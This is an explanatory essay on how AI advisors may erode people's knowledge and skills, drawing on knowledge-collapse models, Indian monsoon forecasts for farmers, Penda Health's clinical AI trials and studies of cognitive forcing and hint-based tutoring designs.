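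General knowledge also makes personal effort more worthwhile, so when there is less of it, people try less and add even less to it. Whether this decline ends in collapse depends on $\epsilon$, the elasticity of effort, which measures how strongly people respond to a change in reward. When the stock of knowledge, $X$, is small, the reward for effort in the model is proportional to $\sqrt{X}$, so people supply effort proportional to $X^{\epsilon/2}$. Keeping the stock steady takes effort proportional to $X^2$. If $\epsilon$ is greater than 4, effort shrinks faster than the amount needed, and a small stock falls to zero. A large stock can last, but only if the AI's advice is not too accurate.

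An elasticity of 4 is a very strong response. At that level, a 10% fall in the reward for effort makes people cut their effort by about a third. Below 4, AI still reduces the community's knowledge but doesn't make it collapse. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured this elasticity.

The collapse depends on two other assumptions in the basic model. The first is that AI contributes no general knowledge of its own. In an extension where AI generates some, Acemoglu and his co-authors find that the community falls to a low level of knowledge instead of zero. The second is that personal advice is worthless to someone without general knowledge. That seems wrong for a farmer whose app gives exact instructions. The farmer can follow a good instruction without understanding it, and the danger is that an instruction is wrong.

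In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the people in each generation of the model are identical and that generations never overlap. Real communities include older people who learned before the AI came and can teach the young. Igloolik's elders are an example, though their case also shows that this protection lasts only while someone is learning from them.

There is some evidence that people are sharing less knowledge in public. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. This doesn't show that people know less. But when a farmer asks an app in private, the neighbours also have one less conversation to learn from.

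In the model, deliberately making AI advice less accurate can prevent collapse. According to the critique, this is politically infeasible, and it would be hard to justify giving a poor farmer worse advice than the service could provide. Improving how people pool what they learn is a better remedy, because it always raises welfare in the model.

In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) describes a different danger, in which a community forgets unusual ideas because AI mostly repeats common ones. In his simulation, people can pay full price to draw from all available knowledge or pay less for an AI that offers only the middle of the range. On a scale from 0 to 1, public knowledge ends up 0.09 from the truth when the AI has no price advantage, 0.22 when it is 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it is half price.

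Farmers might lose a local crop variety that does poorly in most years but survives drought. An advisor that always recommends the best seed for an average year would give them no reason to keep it, and they would notice the loss only when a drought came.

Peterson's figures depend on how much the AI leaves out. His main simulation leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, which is about 45% of all knowledge if knowledge follows a bell curve. The harm is minimal when the cut-off is two standard deviations. The loss also keeps growing only if new generations take the narrower range as complete. People who quickly notice that unusual knowledge is valuable can prevent much of the damage, but a farmer may see a severe drought only a few times in a lifetime, which leaves few chances to notice.

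### One forecast for 38 million farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry began sending farmers AI forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive. The Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, a University of Chicago programme that worked on the project, reports that 38 million farmers received the forecasts up to four weeks in advance. A wrong forecast could mislead all of them in the same season.

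The forecasts covered 13 states, according to Sustainability by Numbers' *Artificial intelligence could dramatically improve weather forecasting*, and farmers got weekly updates by text message. According to University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, the forecasts combined two AI weather models with the India Meteorological Department's historical rainfall records. Farmers could use the forecasts to decide when to plant and whether to buy more seed or switch crops.

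In the first season, the monsoon stopped moving north for 20 days, and the forecasts had predicted the pause, according to Precision Development's *Pioneering AI-powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*. A map in Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* shows a forecast of the dry spell made 15 days ahead. A farmer who sowed just before the pause could have lost the seed.

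The economist Michael Kremer, who helps lead the Chicago programme, estimates that such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. Kulkarni (2026), in *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana*, reports a World Bank finding that AI forecasts saved small farmers in Telangana, the state that now includes Warangal, up to $560. Kremer has a stake in the project's success, and $560 is the maximum saving, but even a small fraction of these gains would justify the cost of sending a text message.

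Still, the 38 million farmers who received a correct forecast all experienced the same monsoon, so the 2025 season is closer to one successful test than to millions. The team had also checked the models against past monsoons, which is better evidence than a single good year. But *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), which describes those checks, notes that most AI weather models learn from the same reconstruction of past rainfall, called ERA5, which has known flaws. Forecasts from different models could therefore be wrong in the same way.

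On 15 May 2026, the India Meteorological Department predicted that the monsoon would reach Kerala, on India's south-western coast, by 26 May, according to Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026), in *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*. The rains came about five days later than the forecast's four-day margin of error allowed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Monsoon* (2026). This miss doesn't count against the AI blend texted to farmers, which was a different forecast. The department launched its own AI monsoon model in May, according to Mukherjee (2026), in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*.

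Farmers would find it hard to catch a mistake like this in advance. They used to judge the season from experience and word of mouth, and they can still look at the sky, but they can't see a monsoon four weeks away. The forecasts also give probabilities, so a late monsoon doesn't prove a forecast wrong. If a service gives the rains an 80% chance of arriving by a certain date, they should arrive later one time in five, and farmers would need many seasons to tell whether they do.

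The forecasts also don't fit the basic model of knowledge collapse, because AI supplies general knowledge that farmers could not have produced themselves. In that model, more general knowledge makes people's own effort more worthwhile. A farmer who knows roughly when the rain will come may have more reason to work out which field to sow first.

### Correcting everyone at once

A single source can also spread a correction to everyone. If 100 farmers got the same wrong idea about a pest from an app, the company can fix the error once and text every user the same day, whereas somebody would have to persuade the farmers one by one if each had a different wrong idea. The monsoon service already sends weekly updates, so it can correct a bad forecast during the season.

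A central service can also detect patterns that can't be seen from one village. Suppose a new crop disease has reached one farm in 10,000. A village of 100 farms has about a 1% chance of having a case. A service with a million users has about 100 affected farmers, and if one in 20 of them asks about the symptoms, it receives five similar questions. Odisha's Ama Krushi service already does something like this with pests.

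The service also has the advantage in noticing errors. If only one user in 100,000 spots an error and reports it, a service with a million users can expect about ten reports, and the chance of getting none is less than 1 in 20,000. A village has too few people to match that at the same rate of detection. But those ten reports may arrive among thousands of mistaken complaints, and someone has to read them, recognise the error and send a correction before the other users act.

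*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, models AI systems that combine people's beliefs and feed the result back to them. In the model, replacing several local or specialised systems with one global system makes learning worse in at least one respect. A system that updates too quickly also can't reliably improve learning, probably because it starts to learn from people who are repeating its own answers. These results are theoretical, but they suggest that separate services for Odisha's rice farmers and Telangana's cotton farmers may be safer than one service for all of India.

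A central service seems better than a village at catching errors that show up clearly in data it already collects. Rain gauges show whether the monsoon came, regardless of what farmers did about the forecast. Nothing comparable records what happened after an app recommended a herbicide or a dose of fertiliser. If nearly everyone follows the recommendation, few fields are left for comparison, and the company may know no more about its mistake than the farmers do. In Wu's case, the company began looking for the source of the error only after his sesame had died.

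## Assistants designed to keep people able to decide for themselves

A company may learn of its AI advisor's mistake only after a crop has died, so the person about to act on the advice usually has the last chance to catch it. Their chance of doing so is affected by whether the assistant shows its advice before or after they have made up their mind, how much of the answer it reveals, and whether it gives them any practice. Designs that keep people thinking also have a drawback, usually that they take more time.

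### Advice that comes after the decision

Clinical officers treat most patients at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. They have three years of training and a year's internship, and they often have no senior colleague to ask. In January 2025 Penda gave about half of them a new version of AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and checks their work in the background.

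The officer examines the patient, orders tests, and records a diagnosis and treatment as before. Whenever the officer finishes a part of the record, the model reviews it and returns a colour. Green means no concern, and yellow marks a comment that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge but can overrule by keeping the original decision. Michigan Public (2026) reported that one officer credited the tool with helping her find an infant's heart murmur she would otherwise have missed.

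Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, analysed 39,849 visits to 57 officers with the tool and 49 without it. Penda had assigned the tool at random within each clinic. Doctors who didn't know which officers had it then judged the records of a random sample of visits. In the main study period, they found fewer errors of every kind in the group with the tool:

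| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The two treatment figures imply an error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 50% with it. These rates are very high, and two doctors reviewing the same visit often disagreed about whether there had been an error. The doctors saw only the notes, which AI Consult prompts officers to write more fully, so part of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better treatment. OpenAI paid for the study and helped to analyse it.

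The result most relevant to skill is the share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record came back red. The model makes this check before the officer has seen any feedback on that part, so it is fairly close to a test of the officer's own work. Among officers with the tool, this share fell from 45% to 35% in 11 weeks. Among the other officers, whose records the model checked without showing them the results, it stayed at 45% to 50%.

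Korom and colleagues concluded that officers had learned from the alerts. They probably had, but some of what they learned may not have been medical. Leaving out vital signs triggered a red alert, so officers could avoid some alerts just by recording them. Managers also coached the officers and showed each one how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. Officers may also take more care when they know the tool is checking their work.

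Penda could find out how much of the improvement would last without the tool by hiding the alerts from officers who are used to them. It would keep recording the colours and see whether red first checks stay at 35% of visits or rise back to 45%. An 80% chance of detecting that rise takes about 370 visits before the alerts are hidden and 370 after. The typical officer with the tool contributed 395 visits to the study, so Penda could test officers individually within a few months. A colonoscopy clinic would need more than twice as many procedures to test one doctor.

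Korom told TIME that Penda probably wouldn't want its clinicians to be completely without the tool. That is understandable, but also a reason to learn how they would manage if the internet failed.

In a later trial at Penda, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tracked the health of 9,691 patients seen by 103 officers in 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Officers with the tool again wrote better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose officers didn't have the tool. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial doesn't settle whether patients benefited. It also didn't test how officers performed without the tool after having used it, and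 Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance could erode their skills.

Officers showed little sign of obeying the advice blindly. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely appropriate, yet officers followed only 195 in full and ignored 232. The experts thought the officers' response was unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of those involved good advice, so the usual mistake was failing to follow it fully.

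A drawback of waiting until people have decided is that they may then stick to their decision. Penda first considered running the check as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then officers had often explained the plan to the patient, and going back on it was uncomfortable. Checking each part of the record as officers complete it lets them change the plan in private.

The design can also make visits longer. In the first study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, though in the later trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Other clinicians may also think less of a doctor who uses AI. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, 276 clinicians each rated the skill of one of three imaginary doctors. The average rating was 5.9 for a doctor who used no AI, 5.0 for one who used it to check a decision,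 and 3.8 for one who used it as the main way of deciding.

### Asking for a first guess

Officers in Nairobi commit to a diagnosis because they have to fill in a record anyway. A farmer who opens a chatbot has no record to fill in, so the designer must find another way to make the farmer think first. Researchers call features that do this cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose.

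*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under the forcing designs, others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the advice. The three designs did about equally well, so the table combines them.

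| Picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing people to think raised their success rate more than threefold when the AI was wrong, though they still did much worse than people with no AI. Across all the meals, it made almost no difference. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people succeeded about 67% of the time with the forcing designs and 72% when they saw the advice at once. This difference could be due to chance, but second-guessing an advisor probably means rejecting some good advice.

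If it is real, whether a forced guess raises overall accuracy depends on how often the advisor is wrong. With an error rate of $e$, the gain on wrong advice outweighs the loss on good advice when

$$0.19\,e > 0.05\,(1-e) \quad\Rightarrow\quad e > 21\%$$

Most advisors worth using are wrong less often than that. For an advisor that errs 3% of the time, a forced guess is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does at least nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Herbicide recipes meet this condition, because a farmer who rejects a good recipe only has to phone a dealer, while one who follows a bad recipe can lose the crop. Questions about the price of maize probably don't meet it.

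Participants also tended to catch wrong advice better with the designs they liked and trusted less. On average, they found the forcing designs more complex than advice shown immediately, but their ratings of whether they would want to use the forcing designs often weren't significantly lower. People who enjoy effortful thinking seemed to benefit more than others.

Asking people to decide before they see the advice may also help them admit what they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were less willing to withhold judgement when they had AI advice. Paying them for accuracy did not bring that willingness back to the level seen without advice. A farmer who writes "not sure" before reading a confident answer at least has a reminder to check it.

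These experiments test how well people catch errors, and people can get better at that without keeping the skill the tool replaces. The logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closer to measuring the skill. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, but they chose to do so, so it is more useful to compare people who were randomly given cheaper or more expensive hints. Once the hints were gone, both groups were equally accurate, but the group that had cheaper hints took 112 seconds per puzzle and the other group took 87. Higher prices for help seem to have made people faster on their own, at least for the next few minutes.

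Making a first guess before consulting AI can be impractical when time is short. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people under time pressure wrote better essays when they had AI from the start than when they first had to work alone. A nurse with a full waiting room faces similar time pressure.

One of the forcing designs in the meal experiment let people choose when to see the advice. Penda had tried this on a large scale in 2024, when its officers had to press a button to consult the AI. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that officers consulted it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits, with use rising from 4% to 47% over eight months. They tended to skip it when they felt confident. This kept them in practice but left their confident mistakes unchecked,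 so the researchers recommended a tool that runs without a request.

Many officers in Korom's comparison group had probably used this earlier version, so the study doesn't compare AI users with people who had never used AI. Obong'o and colleagues did not investigate dependence, and they noted that there is little research on what happens when such tools are withdrawn.

### Hints, tutoring modes and feedback

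Another approach is to give less of the answer over time. A tutor can start with a complete worked example, leave the last step blank in the next one, then the last two, and stop helping when the learner no longer needs it. Teachers call this fading. An app that helps a farmer work out a fertiliser dose might do the whole calculation in the first season, ask the farmer for the field's area and the final multiplication in the second, and only check the farmer's figure in the third.

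AI Consult gives officers less help as they improve, without a planned schedule. They get a pop-up when the model finds a serious problem, so those who make fewer mistakes see fewer pop-ups. This is probably easier to apply to working adults than a fixed sequence of lessons, because it never withholds a warning from someone who needs it. An app that reduced its help on a timetable could leave a farmer without advice in a year with a new pest.

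AI companies now offer modes that favour guiding questions over answers. *Designing Against Deskilling* lists ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode. The Turkish school's guided tutor, which worked in a similar way, prevented the loss in exam marks but didn't raise marks above the control group's. *Designing Against Deskilling* also cites research in which withholding answers discouraged weaker learners and made them more reliant on the system, and other work in which users got round the restriction.

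A learning mode can only help people who choose it, and the Nairobi data suggest that many working people might not. The on-request version of AI Consult offered a comprehensive answer with a short teaching point, and a summary for busy officers. Officers chose the summary in 61% of their requests and the comprehensive answer in 15%. The share of AI-assisted visits in which they used only the comprehensive answer fell from 16% in February to 9% in September. Some officers said they valued the comprehensive answer for learning and for complex cases, but most wanted the summary when a patient was waiting.

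Maier, Schwabe and their co-authors tested a less restrictive approach in *Designing Against Deskilling*. They had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave hints by default and a full answer only on request. After each problem, some people got brief feedback on how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help.

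| Group | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Score on the final test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant with points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant with both | 10% | 64% |

Across the combined groups, people who got feedback scored about 66% on the final test, and the other AI users scored 60%. The evidence for this gain is modest. It passed the researchers' planned one-sided test, but the 95% interval for the odds ratio (0.98 to 2.33) just includes 1, which means no effect. The points made people consult the assistant less often, perhaps even when a hint would have taught them something, and did not improve their scores.

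Feedback seems to have worked by breaking the habit of asking for full answers. About the same share of people asked for at least one full answer with or without feedback. But after asking for one, people without feedback asked for another on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. A farming app could do the same by showing a message that the farmer has asked for the same calculation four times this season, with an offer to show how it works. The message would take a few seconds to read, and the farmer could still get the answer.

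All of this happened in one session, so it doesn't show whether people would keep reading such messages for months or start dismissing them.

### Showing farmers their own results

Practice alone doesn't always produce skill. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied Indonesian seaweed farmers, who start each crop by planting small pieces of seaweed called pods. Many of the farmers had long experience, but they paid no attention to pod size. Trials suggested that this was costly, because pod size was where their methods were furthest from optimal.

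The farmers had handled pods of different sizes for years, so they already had the information. Hanna and colleagues argue that people have to choose what to watch, and that nobody learns from a detail they have decided is unimportant. Access to the trial data did not change what the farmers did until the researchers gave them a summary that pointed out the relationship they had missed. The experiment involved 232 farmers, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Information Provision on Farmer Decision Making in Indonesia*.

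The finding suggests that AI could add to farmers' skill instead of replacing it. An app could record what a farmer did on each part of a field and what each part yielded, then point out a pattern worth testing. A farmer who sees that closely spaced rows did better in two wet years can use that knowledge even without a phone. Telling the farmer to plant closer would produce the same harvest but teach the farmer much less.

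This has two limits. The experiment showed that farmers acted on a relationship when someone pointed it out, but it didn't show that they got better at noticing the next one by themselves. The summary is also only as reliable as its data, and one family's harvests would be as noisy as those in Warangal. The app would therefore have to pool results from many farms or help neighbours run the same comparison.

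Farmer field schools have organised such comparisons for decades without AI. A group of neighbours meets regularly through the season, often beside a plot where they farm one part as usual and try a different practice on another. They count the insects, discuss what to do and compare the harvests. Reviews have generally found gains for farmers who attend, but much less evidence that the knowledge spreads to neighbours who don't. Many of the underlying studies compared participants with non-participants, so some of the apparent gain may come from differences that already existed between the two groups.

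Field schools are also expensive, because they need a trained facilitator and many hours of each farmer's time. An AI advisor could reduce the cost by keeping the records and preparing the summary, the tasks farmers have least reason to practise. Farmers probably learn most from the counting and arguing, so the group should keep doing both.

### Farmers as designers and questioners

Farmers can also help decide how an AI advisor works. Chigozie-Okwum, Jauhar and Jones-Garcia (2026) argue in *Two forms of critical AI literacy and why they matter* that involving farmers makes farming apps more reliable. With an existing chatbot, farmers can tell developers which answers would mislead them and when they would want a human instead. If the developer is building a model from local data, farmers can help define what counts as a healthy crop and where nobody should trust the model.

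AESA points out that a farmer may understand an app's recommendations and still have no influence over the data it uses or the kind of farming it promotes.

*Two forms of critical AI literacy* argues for co-design without evidence from a trial, but Penda's experience gives the argument some support. In response to officers' feedback, Penda relaxed alerts about minor gaps in the patient's history and stopped the tool from requesting tests its clinics didn't have. It also added the green tick because officers had been waiting in case an alert was coming. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% during the first month, when Penda was still making some of these changes, and 13% afterwards. However, managers began coaching officers at about the same time, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the redesign.

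Chigozie-Okwum and colleagues also want farmers to learn to question AI advice by asking what data it relies on, what it assumes about the farm's soil, pests and rainfall, and whether it fits what the community already knows. They note that farmers prefer short, practical answers, but that without the reasons, farmers can only trust the advice or ignore it.

Some of these questions are hard to answer in a field, and asking the chatbot is a weak check. Teaching questions that farmers can answer from another source, such as the label on the bottle, would probably help more. Training may also fade. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than earlier teaching about bias did. A course on questioning AI would therefore work better if the app also displayed the question when it was needed, such as "Does the label list sesame?"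 directly above a spraying recipe.

### Which skills are worth keeping up

Nobody can stay in practice at everything a tool might do. A simple rule is to practise a skill when

$$c < p \times L$$

where $c$ is the yearly cost of practice, $p$ is the chance each year that the tool fails when the person needs it, and $L$ is the loss that practice would prevent. Compulsory manual flying makes sense on this rule even though autopilots rarely fail, because $L$ can include everyone on board.

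Suppose a farmer grows maize worth $1,500 a year and lets an app choose her sowing date. All the numbers are invented. In 5% of years, the app is unavailable or so clearly wrong that she has to decide for herself. In those years she loses $600 of her crop if she is out of practice, but $150 if she is in practice. Being in practice therefore saves her $450 in such a year, so it is worth an average of 0.05 × $450 = $22.50 a year.

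| Way of practising | Yearly cost | Yearly value | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down her own sowing date before opening the app | $3 (two hours' work) | $22.50 | Yes |
| Sow a fifth of the field on her own date | $30 (if her dates yield 10% less) | $22.50 | No |
| Work out fertiliser doses by hand | $6 (four hours' work) | $1 (see below) | No |

Working out fertiliser doses is hardly worth practising because she could get them from a printed table or a dealer if the app failed. Practice would save her perhaps $20, and 5% of that is $1.

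Writing down her own guess at a date takes so little effort that it would be worthwhile even if it preserved only a seventh as much skill as real practice does. A written guess does give her weaker feedback than real practice, because she learns whether she agrees with the app but not which of them was right.

The rule also depends on her circumstances. If losing $600 would force her to sell an ox and cost her another $400 in later seasons, practice prevents a loss of $850 and is worth $42.50 a year. Sowing a fifth of the field on her own date would then also pay for itself, though a household with savings could reasonably skip it.

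Suppose that in another 4% of years the app makes an error that she could notice only if she were in practice, and that practice lets her catch half of these errors, saving $450 each time. That adds 0.04 × 0.5 × $450 = $9 a year to the value of practice. If practice would not help her notice these errors, they add nothing to its value, and she should spend her effort on a check that needs no skill, such as a test strip.

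Her estimate doesn't include the benefit to her neighbours. If the app fails for the whole village and she can advise nine other households before they sow, her skill is worth up to $225 a year to the village, but only $22.50 to her. The village would do well to pay her to sow part of her field by her own judgement. A community can also share the work of keeping up old skills, which answers the complaint that it wastes scarce time. A few people can stay in practice at each skill, as long as the others can reach them in time and they teach someone younger.

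$L$ is the hardest number to find because it depends on how much worse a person is when out of practice. Without a withdrawal test on farmers who use AI, the rule is most useful for comparing cheap practice with expensive practice, and for dropping skills that have an easy substitute.

### When extra effort drives people away

An assistant designed to keep people able to decide for themselves can only help those who keep using it. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), 119 of the 297 participants met the researchers' test for simply copying the text of the task into the AI, even though they could win a bonus for the best work. The researchers warn that people will tend to decline an optional tool that feels less helpful, because its benefits show only later, if at all.

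Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of an ordinary farming app's users make a serious mistake each season. Asking them to think first would halve that to 1%, but a share $s$ of them would switch to a general chatbot, where the rate is 4%. The new design reduces mistakes overall only if

$$0.01\,(1-s) + 0.04\,s < 0.02 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s < \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The app can lose up to a third of its users and still reduce mistakes overall. That limit falls quickly if the benefit is smaller. If thinking first cut mistakes only to 1.8%, the limit would be 9%. A company that tests such a design should therefore count the mistakes of people who leave, which is difficult, or at least count how many leave.

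Penda's officers can't easily avoid AI Consult, since it is part of the record they must complete. They would still have learned to click through alerts without reading them if there were too many, so Penda reserved the pop-up for serious problems. A farmer can open another chatbot within seconds, so a farming app must be much more careful not to annoy people. It could ask farmers for a first guess only when a mistake would be expensive and hard to reverse, such as before spraying a whole field, and answer everything else straight away.

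Users could also choose how much effort the app requires of them. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that fixed obstacles sometimes frustrated users, and suggests letting people adjust them or turn them off. That would keep more people using the tool, but those who rely on it most may be the first to turn the obstacles off. The app should probably keep them on for the few questions where a mistake could destroy a whole crop.
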